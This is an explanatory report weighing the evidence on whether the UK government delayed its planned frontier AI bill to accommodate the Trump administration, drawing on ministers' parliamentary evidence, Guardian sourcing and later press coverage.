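# Was the UK's frontier AI bill delayed to accommodate the Trump administration?

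## What was the frontier AI bill, and when was it due?

The frontier AI bill was a short law that Britain's Labour government planned after winning the general election of July 2024. It was to put legal duties on the few companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government never published a text, and by December 2026 it had not introduced the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying it to align with Donald Trump's administration. Other possible explanations include that the bill was not ready or that Parliament had no time for it.

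### What Labour promised

The bill began as a promise in *Kickstart economic growth*, the economic chapter of the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The chapter gave no date and did not say what the regulation would require. Peter Kyle, the party's technology spokesman, had been a little more specific. The day after the election, the newsletter Transformer noted that he had pledged to put the government's AI testing body on "a statutory footing" and to make frontier companies release their safety data. It also guessed that the regulation would formalise promises the companies had already made. That guess was good, though Kyle did not repeat the demand for safety data when he described the bill to parliamentary committees that autumn.

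The government's first chance to announce the bill was the King's Speech on 17 July 2024. The monarch reads this speech at the opening of each session of Parliament, but the government writes it and uses it to list the bills it plans to introduce. The King said that the government would "seek to establish" a suitable law imposing duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models.

No bill went with those words. In the official briefing notes, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the name of a bill stands in square brackets after most of the legislative promises. The AI sentence follows directly after the Employment Rights Bill and has no brackets. The contents list runs to 40 entries, among them bills on football governance and a Holocaust memorial, and none is for AI. Four of the entries are draft bills, which let a government show Parliament a text before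 committing to it. So ministers had a way to list an unfinished measure, and they did not use it here. (A missing bracket does not always mean an empty promise. The plan to charge VAT on private school fees had none either, and tax changes normally go through a finance bill.)

Euronews (2024) reported that observers had widely predicted an AI law. The trade body techUK, in *The first King's Speech of the new Government sets economic growth*, said it had expected a narrow bill on frontier models and concluded that the government would probably consult further. The government left the bill off the list in July 2024, more than three months before the American election, so there was no Trump administration to accommodate at the time.

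### What the bill was to do

Kyle, by now Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, described the bill's contents to a Lords committee on 5 November 2024, the day of the US election, and to MPs on 3 December, after Trump had won. Both times he named the same two measures. The bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding, and it would turn the AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, into an arm's-length body. The transcripts are the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024) and the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024).

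Kyle called the commitments "the voluntary code", a phrase that, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*, he had used at London Tech Week before the election. There was no single code, and Kyle later asked the Commons committee to correct the phrase to "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits". The summits were international meetings on AI risk, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments made there were not legally binding. At Bletchley, leading companies accepted that governments should have a role in testing their models before release. In Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks they would treat as intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that level.

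The correction matters because Kyle assured MPs that he was not changing the code, "merely putting it on to a statutory footing", but a promise that lets each company set its own limits can't simply be copied into an act. The act would have to specify which models the duty covers, how long before release AISI must get them, how much access is enough, and what happens to a company that refuses, and Kyle's answers settled none of these points.

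Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up AISI in 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Kyle later led. Its researchers test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone mount a cyber-attack, but they depend on companies to give them access. Two years after Kyle's evidence, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to a model before release. Kyle wanted to make AISI an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day, so that no minister, "including me", could play games with it. He also wanted its long-term objectives written into statute. These changes would have made it harder for a later government to close or redirect the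 institute.

Testing before release was the core of the plan and the only duty on companies that Kyle spelled out to the Lords, where he spoke of "a compulsion". He reasoned that once a model is in use, the existing regulators for medicine, energy and so on can deal with its effects in their own fields. Before release, a general-purpose model belongs to no field, so no regulator is responsible for it, and AISI was to fill that gap. Release can also be hard to undo. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says developers can do little to control open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can download, once they are released. Kyle also did not think that anyone could go on television and defend leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code.

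Focusing on that moment also kept the bill short. Kyle told MPs that he did not want a law that "tries to name every possible use" of AI. Dr Allison Gardner, the Labour MP questioning him, was uneasy about this and pressed him on harms that appear only after release, when one regulator hands over to another. Kyle left those harms to the regulators.

As Kyle described it, the bill would have left out a good deal. When Lord Strasburger asked whether AISI would have "teeth" to step in if it found a model unsafe, Kyle talked about AISI's statutory footing and the need for global standards, but mentioned no power to stop a release. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. The gaps included the lack of a legal right of access to models, which Kyle's bill would have addressed. His descriptions did not cover several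 others, including compulsory incident reporting, a power to halt deployment and protection for whistleblowers.

The bill was modest and, by Kyle's account, would have required little that the companies had not already promised. A modest bill gives Washington less to object to, which makes the Guardian's explanation somewhat harder to believe. But a company may mind a legal duty far more than a promise it is free to drop, and most of the companies in question are American.

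### How a bill gets to Parliament

A government bill starts with the minister in charge deciding what the law should do and getting the agreement of ministers whose departments it affects. The department then usually publishes a consultation, which sets out proposals for companies and the public to comment on, and revises its plans in response. After that, its lawyers write instructions for the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, the specialist government lawyers who draft bills.

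The department also has to win a slot in the legislative programme. Departments ask for more bills than Parliament has time to debate, so a cabinet committee decides which go forward. The Leader of the House of Commons, the minister who manages government business there, chairs the committee. The government can introduce the bill only once it has a slot. At introduction, also called first reading, a clerk reads out the bill's title without debate and Parliament publishes the text. Debate and amendments follow over the next months.

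The order is looser in practice, and a determined minister can get a slot quickly. Kyle told the Lords committee that he had a classified briefing on cyber-security on his first day in office and asked the Leader of the House for an extra bill within a couple of days. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the King's Speech less than a fortnight after he took the job, but it did not reach Parliament until November 2025. A year later, the government was still promising to pass it in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

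The cyber bill came from the same department, had an eager minister and was on the list of bills in the King's Speech, but it was still introduced sixteen months after the speech. The frontier AI bill was not on that list. Its lateness alone is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause.

Ministers' policy arguments, the drafting and the bidding for parliamentary slots all happen in private. Outsiders see only the King's Speech, the consultation and the bill's introduction. After July 2024, the next formal step expected for the frontier AI bill was a consultation, and none came out that year. A delay looks much the same from the outside whether ministers cannot agree, the drafters are behind, another bill has taken the slot or Downing Street has told everyone to wait. Anyone trying to identify the cause has to rely on what ministers say in public and what insiders tell journalists.

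### The dates that passed

Neither the manifesto nor the King's Speech set a date for the bill. The later dates in the table come from press reports of what ministers intended, so they are less firm than promises made in Parliament. The Guardian gave "summer 2025" only as the earliest likely time.

| Expected time | Where the date comes from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2024, in the King's Speech | Predictions by Euronews and techUK | The King read one sentence on AI legislation; the government listed no bill |
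| Before Christmas 2024 | Ministers' original plan, as the Guardian reported in February 2025 | Kyle described the bill to MPs on 3 December; the government published neither a consultation nor a bill |
| Summer 2025 at the earliest | The same Guardian report | No bill; in June 2025 word came that ministers now wanted a wider one |
| The session expected from May 2026 | Press reports of June 2025 | The 2026–27 session began; ministers had introduced no frontier AI bill by early December 2026 |

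At the start of December 2026, the government still had no frontier AI bill and no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer and abolished DSIT, had just told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come first.

Two other measures are easy to confuse with the frontier AI bill. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If Parliament passes the clause, ministers will have something close to the testing power Kyle wanted. Separately, the MP Alex Sobel has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that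 far exceeds human abilities. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, but the government declined, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

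## What did the press report in early 2025, and on what evidence?

The claim that ministers delayed the frontier AI bill to align with the Trump administration or avoid friction with it (the "Washington explanation") comes almost entirely from one newspaper article. On 24 February 2025, five weeks after Trump took office, Eleni Courea reported in the Guardian that ministers had delayed the bill as the government sought to align itself with his administration. She cited anonymous sources, whom she identified only as Labour.

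### Three claims with different support

Courea claimed that the bill had slipped from before Christmas to the summer at the earliest, that Trump's election had made ministers think again, and that they wanted to align with Washington. The first claim could be true even if the other two were false.

The date has the best support. Three Labour sources gave it, and people around a government tend to know such dates because advisers and party managers plan their work around them. The sources may not be independent, though, if they all heard the date at the same briefing. The bill was delayed as they said, and by June it had been delayed again, past the summer, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*.

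The evidence linking the delay to Trump is much weaker. It came from one Labour source, whom Courea described as briefed on the legislation. The source connected the delay with Trump and said ministers were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

Courea quoted nobody as saying that the government aimed to align with the Trump administration. That was the Guardian's own summary of what the government was doing. Two recent events made it a natural summary, though neither concerned the bill. Britain and the United States had both just refused to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, and Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador in Washington, had drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment, as City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* also noted. According to the Law Gazette, a government spokesperson told the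 BBC that Britain had not signed the Paris declaration because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security.

The briefed source's account to the Guardian fits two different explanations. One is that ministers feared Trump's officials would take offence at a law aimed mostly at American companies, and might retaliate. The other is that Trump was scrapping American rules on AI, so a British testing duty would now compare badly with the American regime and companies might invest elsewhere. The second explanation could be true even if no American official had considered the bill.

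The remark about attractiveness to companies fits the second story better. If that story is right, "align" is slightly misleading, since ministers would have been competing with the United States for investment, not trying to please its government. The source mentioned no American demand. So even if the first story is true, the evidence supports at most anticipatory accommodation, which means that a government holds a policy back because it expects another government to object, without any demand from that government.

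Worry about investment also predated Trump's return. When the government left the bill out of the King's Speech in July 2024, a technology executive told the Financial Times of a suspicion that ministers "didn't want to upset their growth narrative". GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer what's next for AI in the UK* repeated the remark. This was an outsider's guess and did not involve Trump, but it is close to the motive that the briefed source gave seven months later.

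### Was there a bill to delay?

The Guardian's two quoted sources seem to disagree about whether a bill existed. A senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like", while the briefed source said a version of the bill had been prepared months earlier. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* repeated the Labour source's words the next day.

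If ministers had no firm proposals in February 2025, they had nothing to introduce, and the delay can be explained without Trump. But if they had a finished bill, someone must have had a reason for holding it back.

Both sources could have been telling the truth. Feryal Clark, the junior minister for AI, said in a written answer on 14 October 2024 that a "full public consultation" would begin "shortly" and would inform the proposals put to Parliament, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Any bill that officials wrote before that consultation was provisional, so a senior figure could fairly say that nothing about it was settled. The word "version" is also vague, since it could mean clauses from the government's specialist drafters or a few pages of instructions for them.

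Another way to reconcile the two is more favourable to the Washington explanation. The proposals may have been firm in the autumn and become less definite after ministers had second thoughts, so the lack of hard proposals in February would be a result of the rethink. The senior source's remark can't rule this out, because it describes the state of the bill on one day without explaining how it got there.

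The senior source's account is hard to reconcile with what the government had published a few weeks earlier. In its January 2025 reply to a Commons committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult "shortly" on proposals for binding rules on the companies that build the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) summarises the reply. The promise suggests that the department already had proposals, but departments do make such promises before the work is done, and Kyle's evidence to Parliament the previous autumn had left most of the hard details open. Most likely, officials had a text, or an outline of one, covering his two measures, but ministers had yet to agree on how the duties would work.

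Counting "months ago" back from late February dates that text to December at the latest, and it could well predate the American election on 5 November. Computing paraphrased the phrase as "before Christmas", which leaves unclear whether the text came before or after the election. If the text already existed in October, when Clark was promising a consultation shortly, something other than Trump's victory was holding up the consultation at that stage.

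### What a Labour source can know

Newspapers keep the label "Labour source" vague to protect people. It could refer to a cabinet minister, a party official or a backbencher's researcher, and "senior" narrows it only a little. A source "briefed on the legislation" has been told about the bill but may not have been present when ministers decided to wait.

Someone in that position can know that a text exists and that its date has moved, but the reason is harder to know. The source would have heard whatever reason ministers or officials chose to give, and people choose such reasons partly for their effect. Trump would have been a convenient excuse for a department that was behind with its work, since nobody could blame the department for him. Motives inside a government are also usually mixed. A technology secretary, a chancellor and a foreign policy adviser could each have favoured waiting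 for a different reason, and someone briefed by one of them would have heard only that person's reason.

People also talk to reporters for a purpose. A supporter of the bill might have hoped that a story about giving in to Trump would embarrass ministers in front of Labour MPs and get the bill moving. Someone closer to ministers might have wanted to let American companies know, quietly, that no law was coming. Both would have had reason to put Trump at the centre of the story, so his prominence in it is weaker evidence than it seems. The senior source's remark about missing proposals would have served fewer purposes, which is a mild reason to trust it, though it did help defend the government against the charge that it had dropped a finished bill.

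In response, a government spokesperson said that ministers were refining their proposals and would launch a public consultation "in due course", according to City AM. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied a connection with Trump. Press officers often avoid repeating an awkward claim even to deny it, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence that the claim was true.

### What other reporters had found

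Reports from the months before Courea's article are useful because their writers could not have relied on it. They support the date she gave but weaken the case for a link with Trump's election.

On 6 November 2024, the day after the US election, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that Britain would legislate on AI risks in the next year. The newspaper's report, whose opening Slashdot reproduced in *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, added that he would present the bill in the current parliament, which could run until 2029. Tech Monitor's report on the same speech said "the current parliamentary session", which implied a much earlier deadline because a session normally lasts a year or two.

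Kyle's choice of words is a little odd if ministers were then planning to publish the bill before Christmas, about seven weeks away. A minister that close to publication would probably have said "soon" or "this year", so the Christmas target may already have been in doubt. He was speaking within hours of Trump's victory, too early for ministers to have carefully reconsidered their plans in response. He may also have just been cautious, as ministers tend to be about dates.

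The promise still stood a week later. On 13 November, Frank Hersey (2024) wrote in *UK's AI funding experiment foreshadows likely legislative approach*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the government had promised frontier legislation at some point in its first year. That year ended in July 2025, so "summer at the earliest" was hardly a delay by that timetable. The delay Courea reported was against a target that ministers had mostly kept private.

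By January 2025 outsiders could see that the timetable was slipping. The law firm Osborne Clarke told clients in its *Regulatory Outlook* that the consultation expected after the autumn's announcements had not appeared. It said the consultation would probably come fairly early in 2025, but that the timing was unclear.

The government's wording gives a rough idea of when its plans changed. In October it said the consultation was coming "shortly", and it used the same word in the reply that SCL reported on 17 January, three days before Trump's inauguration. By late February it was saying "in due course", a noncommittal stock phrase. In April the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that the consultation would start "later this year" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

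So the government's wording weakened between mid-January and late February. In those weeks Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and his vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" in Paris. If Trump changed ministers' minds, the timing fits his first weeks in office better than his election. But this evidence is weak, because replies to committees take weeks to clear and the word "shortly" in the January reply may have been out of date when the government published it.

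Other newsrooms added little about the cause. The Times reported that Kyle met executives from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in his first three months in the job, according to Computing's *IT Essentials*, an opinion column that linked the delay to the closeness between Trump and the big technology companies. The meetings are relevant to lobbying, but they don't show what the executives said about the bill or whether ministers listened. Later, in December 2025, Politico's Tom Bristow broke the news that the bill was very unlikely to happen at all, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). As these accounts relay it, neither newsroom's reporting confirms what Courea's briefed source said about Trump.

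### How the story hardened as others repeated it

Within a month, the trade press, a business newspaper and a law firm's website had all reported that the bill was delayed to accommodate the Trump administration. Nearly all of this coverage goes back to Courea's sources, so the explanation had less independent support than the number of outlets suggested. City AM attributed the new date to "three labour sources" without naming the Guardian, and a reader could easily have taken its article for a second investigation. Its sources are almost certainly the same three people Courea spoke to, because the number of sources, the old date and the new date all match her report.

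Other accounts credited the Guardian but changed what it had reported, and they differed on both the length of the delay and the reason for it. They include a law firm's note to clients, Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), and an article on the technology site TechRepublic, Fiona Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp* (2025). Academic commentary followed in Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*.

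| Account | Length of the delay | Reason given | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | "Six months" in the headline, summer at the earliest in the text | Fear of a backlash from the new American administration | No new source on the bill |
| City AM | At least until summer 2025 | Ministers were reassessing their approach in light of American deregulation | Comments from two lawyers |
| Lewis Silkin | Until summer 2025, "if at all" | A "strategic decision" to align with US policies | A critical remark by Lord Holmes |
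| Jackson | Not before the summer | An attempt "to please" the Trump administration | An MP's later remarks to the Guardian |
| Queen Mary University of London | Indefinite | Geopolitics, including a wish to avoid tariffs, as the media explained it | No new source on the bill |

Computing made a stronger claim without adding evidence. It reported that fears of an American backlash had "repeatedly delayed" the bill, but gave no source for this. The Trump administration was then 36 days old, and the government had first passed over the bill in July 2024, when Biden was still president. Computing's account of the briefed source's explanation mentioned Britain's attractiveness as a place for AI work, but not Trump.

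The trade body GSA then reposted the opening of that article on 25 February as *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* (2025). The repost includes the sentence about a backlash but stops just before the paragraph that names the Guardian and quotes the senior Labour source. Anyone who read only the repost would have seen the claim that fear of Washington had repeatedly delayed the bill, but not who made it or that a senior Labour figure thought there were no proposals to delay.

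Lewis Silkin's lawyers first wrote, crediting the Guardian, that the government "may be seeking" to align with the United States. Their closing analysis treated alignment as a strategic decision, though they had added no evidence that ministers had made one. They quoted Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, who thought the government "seems to have changed tack" and sided with the US and Big Tech. Holmes was reviving his own AI bill that spring, so he had an interest in the subject and a reason to criticise the government's inaction. His use of "seems" suggests that he was judging from the outside.

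The Queen Mary commentary referred to an "announcement" that the government was delaying the bill indefinitely, but the government was still promising a consultation and a law. The commentary did attribute the geopolitical explanation for the delay to the media rather than present it as established fact.

Jackson's article of 24 March used newer evidence. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had told the Guardian that she once believed the bill was "coming soon" and now worried that it was not. Unlike Courea's sources, she gave her name, and her committee's job is to scrutinise Kyle's department. But she did not claim to know why the bill was late. She said the committee had asked Lord Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach to AI. Vallance replied that there was "no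 Bill at the moment". Jackson's headline described a delay "to appease" Trump's camp, presenting as fact what Onwurah had raised only as a question.

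## What did ministers say when asked about the delay?

Ministers never publicly gave the Trump administration as a reason for the bill's delay, but no explicit denial has been found either. MPs and peers often asked when the bill would come, but seldom asked why it was late. Ministers' answers changed considerably between November 2024 and March 2026. Kyle first promised a bill with two measures. During 2025 ministers spoke of proposals they were still refining, and by early 2026 they mostly answered questions about AI law by describing Britain's existing rules.

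### Kyle's promises in late 2024

Kyle gave evidence to the Lords Science and Technology Committee on 5 November 2024, while Americans were still voting. Lord Strasburger asked him whether the planned regulation would differ much from the European Union's, and whether the American technology giants might "lump us in" with the EU. The reaction of American companies was therefore already a worry in Parliament before anyone knew that Trump had won. Kyle did not address how the companies might react. He said "I will be introducing legislation that will do two things" and described the two measures, but gave no date.

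Kyle also told Strasburger that Britain had to set global standards and "work internationally as well as domestically", with like-minded countries and, as far as possible, with China. Kyle intended this international work to go on alongside a British law. Three months later, Vallance emphasised other countries' rules much more.

The next day, at the Financial Times conference, Kyle promised to legislate in the next year. The newspaper reported that he spoke on "Wednesday", and Slashdot posted its report on Wednesday 6 November, so the date is certain. "In the next year" could mean within twelve months or during 2025, and the reports paraphrase Kyle on this point, so they don't show which he meant. Makaryan (2024), in *Policy Highlights, Week of November 4, 2025* (the title misprints the year), took him to mean that the government would introduce a bill in 2025. On either reading, the deadline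 had passed by the end of 2025 without a bill.

Kyle still seemed committed to legislation when he appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December, four weeks after Trump's victory. He told MPs that "the time has come" to give the voluntary commitments a legal basis. He also tried to reassure the companies, saying twice that he was not disrupting the level of regulation they had already accepted. He explained that he was stressing this because the sector "might be listening". He also wanted models from America and Britain to "get there first". Worry about Washington could explain these remarks, but any technology secretary who wanted companies to invest might have said the same.

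The Guardian reported in February 2025 that Kyle had appeared to suggest in December that the bill was at an advanced stage. That is a fair impression of his tone, but he had told MPs only what the bill would do. He did not say whether anyone had drafted it, when the consultation would start or when he would introduce it.

At the end of that session, Kyle was asked about disinformation on social media. He said Britain could not make platforms safer by acting alone and would need "a degree of statecraft", particularly with the United States. His answer shows that he expected to have to deal with the American government when he regulated technology companies, but it is not evidence about the frontier AI bill's timetable.

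### Two documents in January 2025

The government published its reply to the Commons committee, which promised to consult "shortly", on 10 January 2025, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). That was ten days before Trump's inauguration.

The reply left open how the law would capture the most powerful models, which the government intended to work out through the consultation, according to the law firm summary A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The reply also described AISI's future legal status as a way to strengthen its role in "voluntary collaboration" with developers. That is milder than the "compulsion" Kyle had described to the Lords, although the same reply promised binding rules for the companies.

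Three days later, the UK government replied to a plan for the AI industry by Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom Kyle had asked for recommendations. In its reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), it promised that DSIT would consult on legislation covering the critical risks of "the next generation of the most powerful AI models", with a delivery time of "Spring 2025".

The government's answer to Clifford's recommendation on supporting AISI made three promises: to settle AISI's funding in coming spending reviews, to consult on legislation and to make AISI a statutory body. The spring date can't apply to all three, because ministers could not have made AISI a statutory body by then without an act of Parliament. The law firm Burges Salmon took spring as the date of the consultation, which is the most natural reading.

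If that is right, the bill could hardly have arrived before the summer, because a consultation commonly runs for two or three months and ministers then have to respond to it. A reader of the government's own documents could have worked this out a week before Trump took office. Six weeks later, the Guardian's anonymous sources gave the date as "summer at the earliest" and attributed it to a rethink. Trump's election might still have contributed to the delay from Christmas to the spring, but his actions as president could not have, because he had not yet taken office.

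### Vallance's evidence on 11 February

The fullest public exchange about Trump and the bill took place on 11 February 2025, when Lord Vallance, the science minister, gave evidence to the same Commons committee. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI three weeks earlier. The transcript is the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025).

The two witnesses, Vallance and Alexandra Jones, the department's director general for science, were not obvious people to ask about the bill. The session covered Vallance's whole science portfolio, and only a handful of its 76 questions concerned the bill. When Kyle appeared before the Lords committee in November, he had also brought Emran Mian, the director general for digital technologies. Vallance and Jones may have known less about the bill than Kyle and Mian did.

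Jon Pearce, a Labour MP, asked what stage the bill had reached and whether it would strengthen the government's ability to test models before release. Vallance replied that the government was "committed to bringing it forward in the legislative programme" and would consult "in due course", but that he could not give "any more timelines". He did not answer the question about testing. Instead he asked what the "appropriate regulation" for cutting-edge models might be, as if this were undecided, although Kyle had told the same committee ten weeks earlier exactly what he planned to do.

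Ministers were working to a spring timetable on 13 January, but by 11 February they were saying only "in due course", so the government's position changed between those dates. That timing fits the Washington explanation, but not a popular version of it, in which JD Vance's attack on "excessive regulation" at the Paris summit changed ministers' minds. Vance spoke on the same day that Vallance gave evidence, and officials normally prepare a minister's answers in advance.

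Pearce then asked whether Trump's repeal of Biden's order had "affected the drafting of the Bill" or AISI's partnership with its American counterparts. Vallance replied, "As I said, there is no Bill at the moment". He said there was "a series of discussions around what it might look like" and that there would be a consultation in due course. He added that AISI was "going ahead exactly as it always has" and that he was sure people in Paris would be discussing such matters that day. Pearce asked Jones whether she had anything to add, and she did not.

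Vallance said, in effect, that nothing had changed at AISI. He objected to the word "drafting" in the question about the bill, because if there was no bill, nobody could have altered its text. That is logical, but it leaves open the possibility that Trump's return was the reason there was still no bill. Vallance neither confirmed nor denied this, and nobody asked him again.

### What a non-answer can prove

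Vallance's failure to say no is some evidence that Trump had something to do with the delay. If Trump had nothing to do with it, Vallance could have just said no. The ministerial code expects ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament to offer their resignation, so a minister who can't truthfully say no has a strong reason to talk about something else.

But Vallance had other reasons to avoid a plain answer. He may not have known. A "no" would have committed his boss, Kyle, to a position on a subject Kyle was handling. It might also have produced a headline about Britain ignoring Trump on the day British and American officials were together in Paris. Ministers also dodge harmless questions out of habit, and Vallance had just dodged a question unrelated to America, about testing.

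Vallance's reply is only weak evidence that Trump was behind the delay. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Vallance was 90% likely to avoid the question if Trump was behind it and 60% likely to avoid it if Trump wasn't. Someone who had thought there was a 30% chance that Trump was behind the delay should then raise that to about 39%. The reply would be strong evidence only if ministers with nothing to hide nearly always answered directly, and the rest of this record suggests that they don't.

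The first half of his reply, "There is no Bill at the moment", is more useful because it is a factual claim by a named minister to a parliamentary committee. It matches what a senior Labour source told the Guardian, that there were no hard proposals, though the source could have been repeating the government's line. The minister's claim also doesn't contradict Kyle, since a minister can intend to legislate, and know what he wants in the legislation, long before the government has a text that it would call a bill.

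### The argument for waiting for other countries

Later in the session, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, asked whether Britain and the EU would end up with different rules. Vallance said it was "pretty pointless" for one country to have completely bespoke regulation, because AI is a global field. He said countries tend to diverge at first, while they work out what to do, but soon have to harmonise so that companies can build products for an international market. Britain was therefore working closely with the EU and the United States to find rules and technical standards they could share.

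He returned to the point when peers questioned him again on 21 July. He said that AI regulation was not a domestic issue and that Britain had to deal with it together with "our colleagues in the US and in the EU", according to Hansard (2025), the official record of debates in Parliament.

This is the closest any minister came to publicly giving a reason for letting American policy affect the bill. If Britain wants its rules to match other countries' rules, it has to consider what those countries do. In February 2025 the EU had a binding AI law and the new American government had just scrapped its predecessor's order on AI, so Britain could not match both. If Britain waited for the three to converge, a White House opposed to regulation could delay a British law without commenting on it.

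Still, Vallance did not say that Britain was waiting. He made the remark in February in reply to a question about Europe, and on both occasions he named the EU and promised a British consultation. His argument also fits Kyle's bill better than it first appears, because the bill was to be based on commitments that companies had made at international summits. The legal duty would have been British, but its content would have been partly international. Kyle had also called for global standards on the day of the American election, so the idea did not begin as a response to Trump's victory. Ministers had since begun using the international argument to explain why the law needed time.

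### Onwurah's challenge in March

Onwurah told the Guardian in March that her committee had asked Vallance about Vance and Elon Musk, but this does not quite match the February exchanges. Pearce had asked about Trump's repeal of Biden's order, and Onwurah had mentioned the criticism of Europe in Paris, but only to ask whether Britain and the EU would diverge. She may have combined the two questions, or the committee may have raised the matter with Vallance again.

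DSIT's reply, which Jackson reproduced on 24 March, did not mention America. A spokesperson said the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward AI legislation" and was still refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment". The department had used much the same wording in February, when the Guardian's story appeared. Its silence about America deserves slightly more weight than Vallance's, because it had had a month to prepare a denial and a senior Labour MP had now raised the question explicitly. The difference is small because the press office was plainly reusing an agreed statement.

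The reference to investment is more telling. In December, Kyle had justified the bill mainly by pointing to the power of the technology, but DSIT was now presenting it as a way to attract companies.

### Proposals that nobody saw

Ministers kept promising a consultation for most of 2025. The table shows what they said about timing over that period. It draws on Vallance's answers and two Lords debates in Hansard: *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, from June, and *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), from November.

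| Date in 2025 | What the government said about timing |
|---|---|
| 13 January | Consultation, apparently in "Spring 2025" |
| 11 February | Consultation "in due course" |
| 29 April | Consultation "later this year" |
| 5 June | "Hope to launch" a consultation before the end of the year |
| 2 July | "Looking at the case for legislation" |
| 21 July | "Preparing a consultation"; an update "in due course" |
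| 17 November | "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" |

The promises weakened and then became firmer again. In January the government had agreed with the Commons committee that Britain needed an AI law. In July, when Vallance was asked for the date the consultation would start, he wrote that the government was looking at the case for a law (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Less than three weeks later he told the Lords that the government was preparing the consultation. It looks as if ministers had not made up their minds and whoever wrote each answer avoided saying so in a slightly different way.

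PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* quotes Kyle as saying in July 2024, when Biden was president, "We remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation". A minister used the same sentence in the Lords in June 2025, five months into Trump's term, so it is no guide to what ministers intended.

As the bill's date slipped, its subject also seemed to change. On 29 April Vallance told the Lords that the consultation would deal with "the newer models", by which he meant artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can) and "superintelligence, as it arrives" (Parallel Parliament). *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist* (Hersey, 2025) concluded that ministers were holding the bill back for more advanced AI than people had expected. If so, this was a large change, because Kyle's bill was to cover the models that American companies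 were about to release. A law about future systems would have put no duty on anyone for the time being and given the Trump administration little to object to.

Vallance may not have meant anything so definite. In February he had described frontier models as those on the way to general intelligence, and in April he also said the law would cover "new, cutting-edge AI". When the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose asked for the bill's scope, timing and purpose, Vallance spoke only about its scope.

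Peers also raised the American question indirectly that day. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration meant it was going backwards on AI safety. Vallance said it was "most certainly not". Baroness Kramer, from the same party, asked which words the government had wanted to remove from the declaration. Vallance offered to write to her.

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that on 25 June Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, was asked in the Commons when he would bring forward proposals. He replied, "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them". Taken literally, this means that there were no proposals, although DSIT had been saying since February that it was refining them. Bryant may not have chosen his words carefully, since he went on to joke that the questioner was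 like Eeyore, and the follow-up was about copyright. Still, his answer fits Vallance's "no Bill" better than it fits the idea that a finished bill was being held back.

A few minutes later the Liberal Democrat spokesperson mentioned Trump by name, citing his plan to stop American states regulating AI for ten years. The spokesperson said Britain could not trust the United States to regulate AI sensibly and asked the government to support an international safety agency based in Britain. Bryant called this "a fair point" and said ministers were considering it. He probably meant the agency. But a minister under orders not to offend Washington would have been wise to distance himself from the rest of the question, and Bryant did not.

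In July Vallance finally gave a reason for the delay. He told peers that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" and that a rushed consultation would produce bad rules. But holding a consultation is itself a way to avoid rushing a law, and publishing one would have committed ministers only to reading the replies. A wish to get the law right can explain a long gap between a consultation and a bill, but it is a poor explanation for never starting the consultation.

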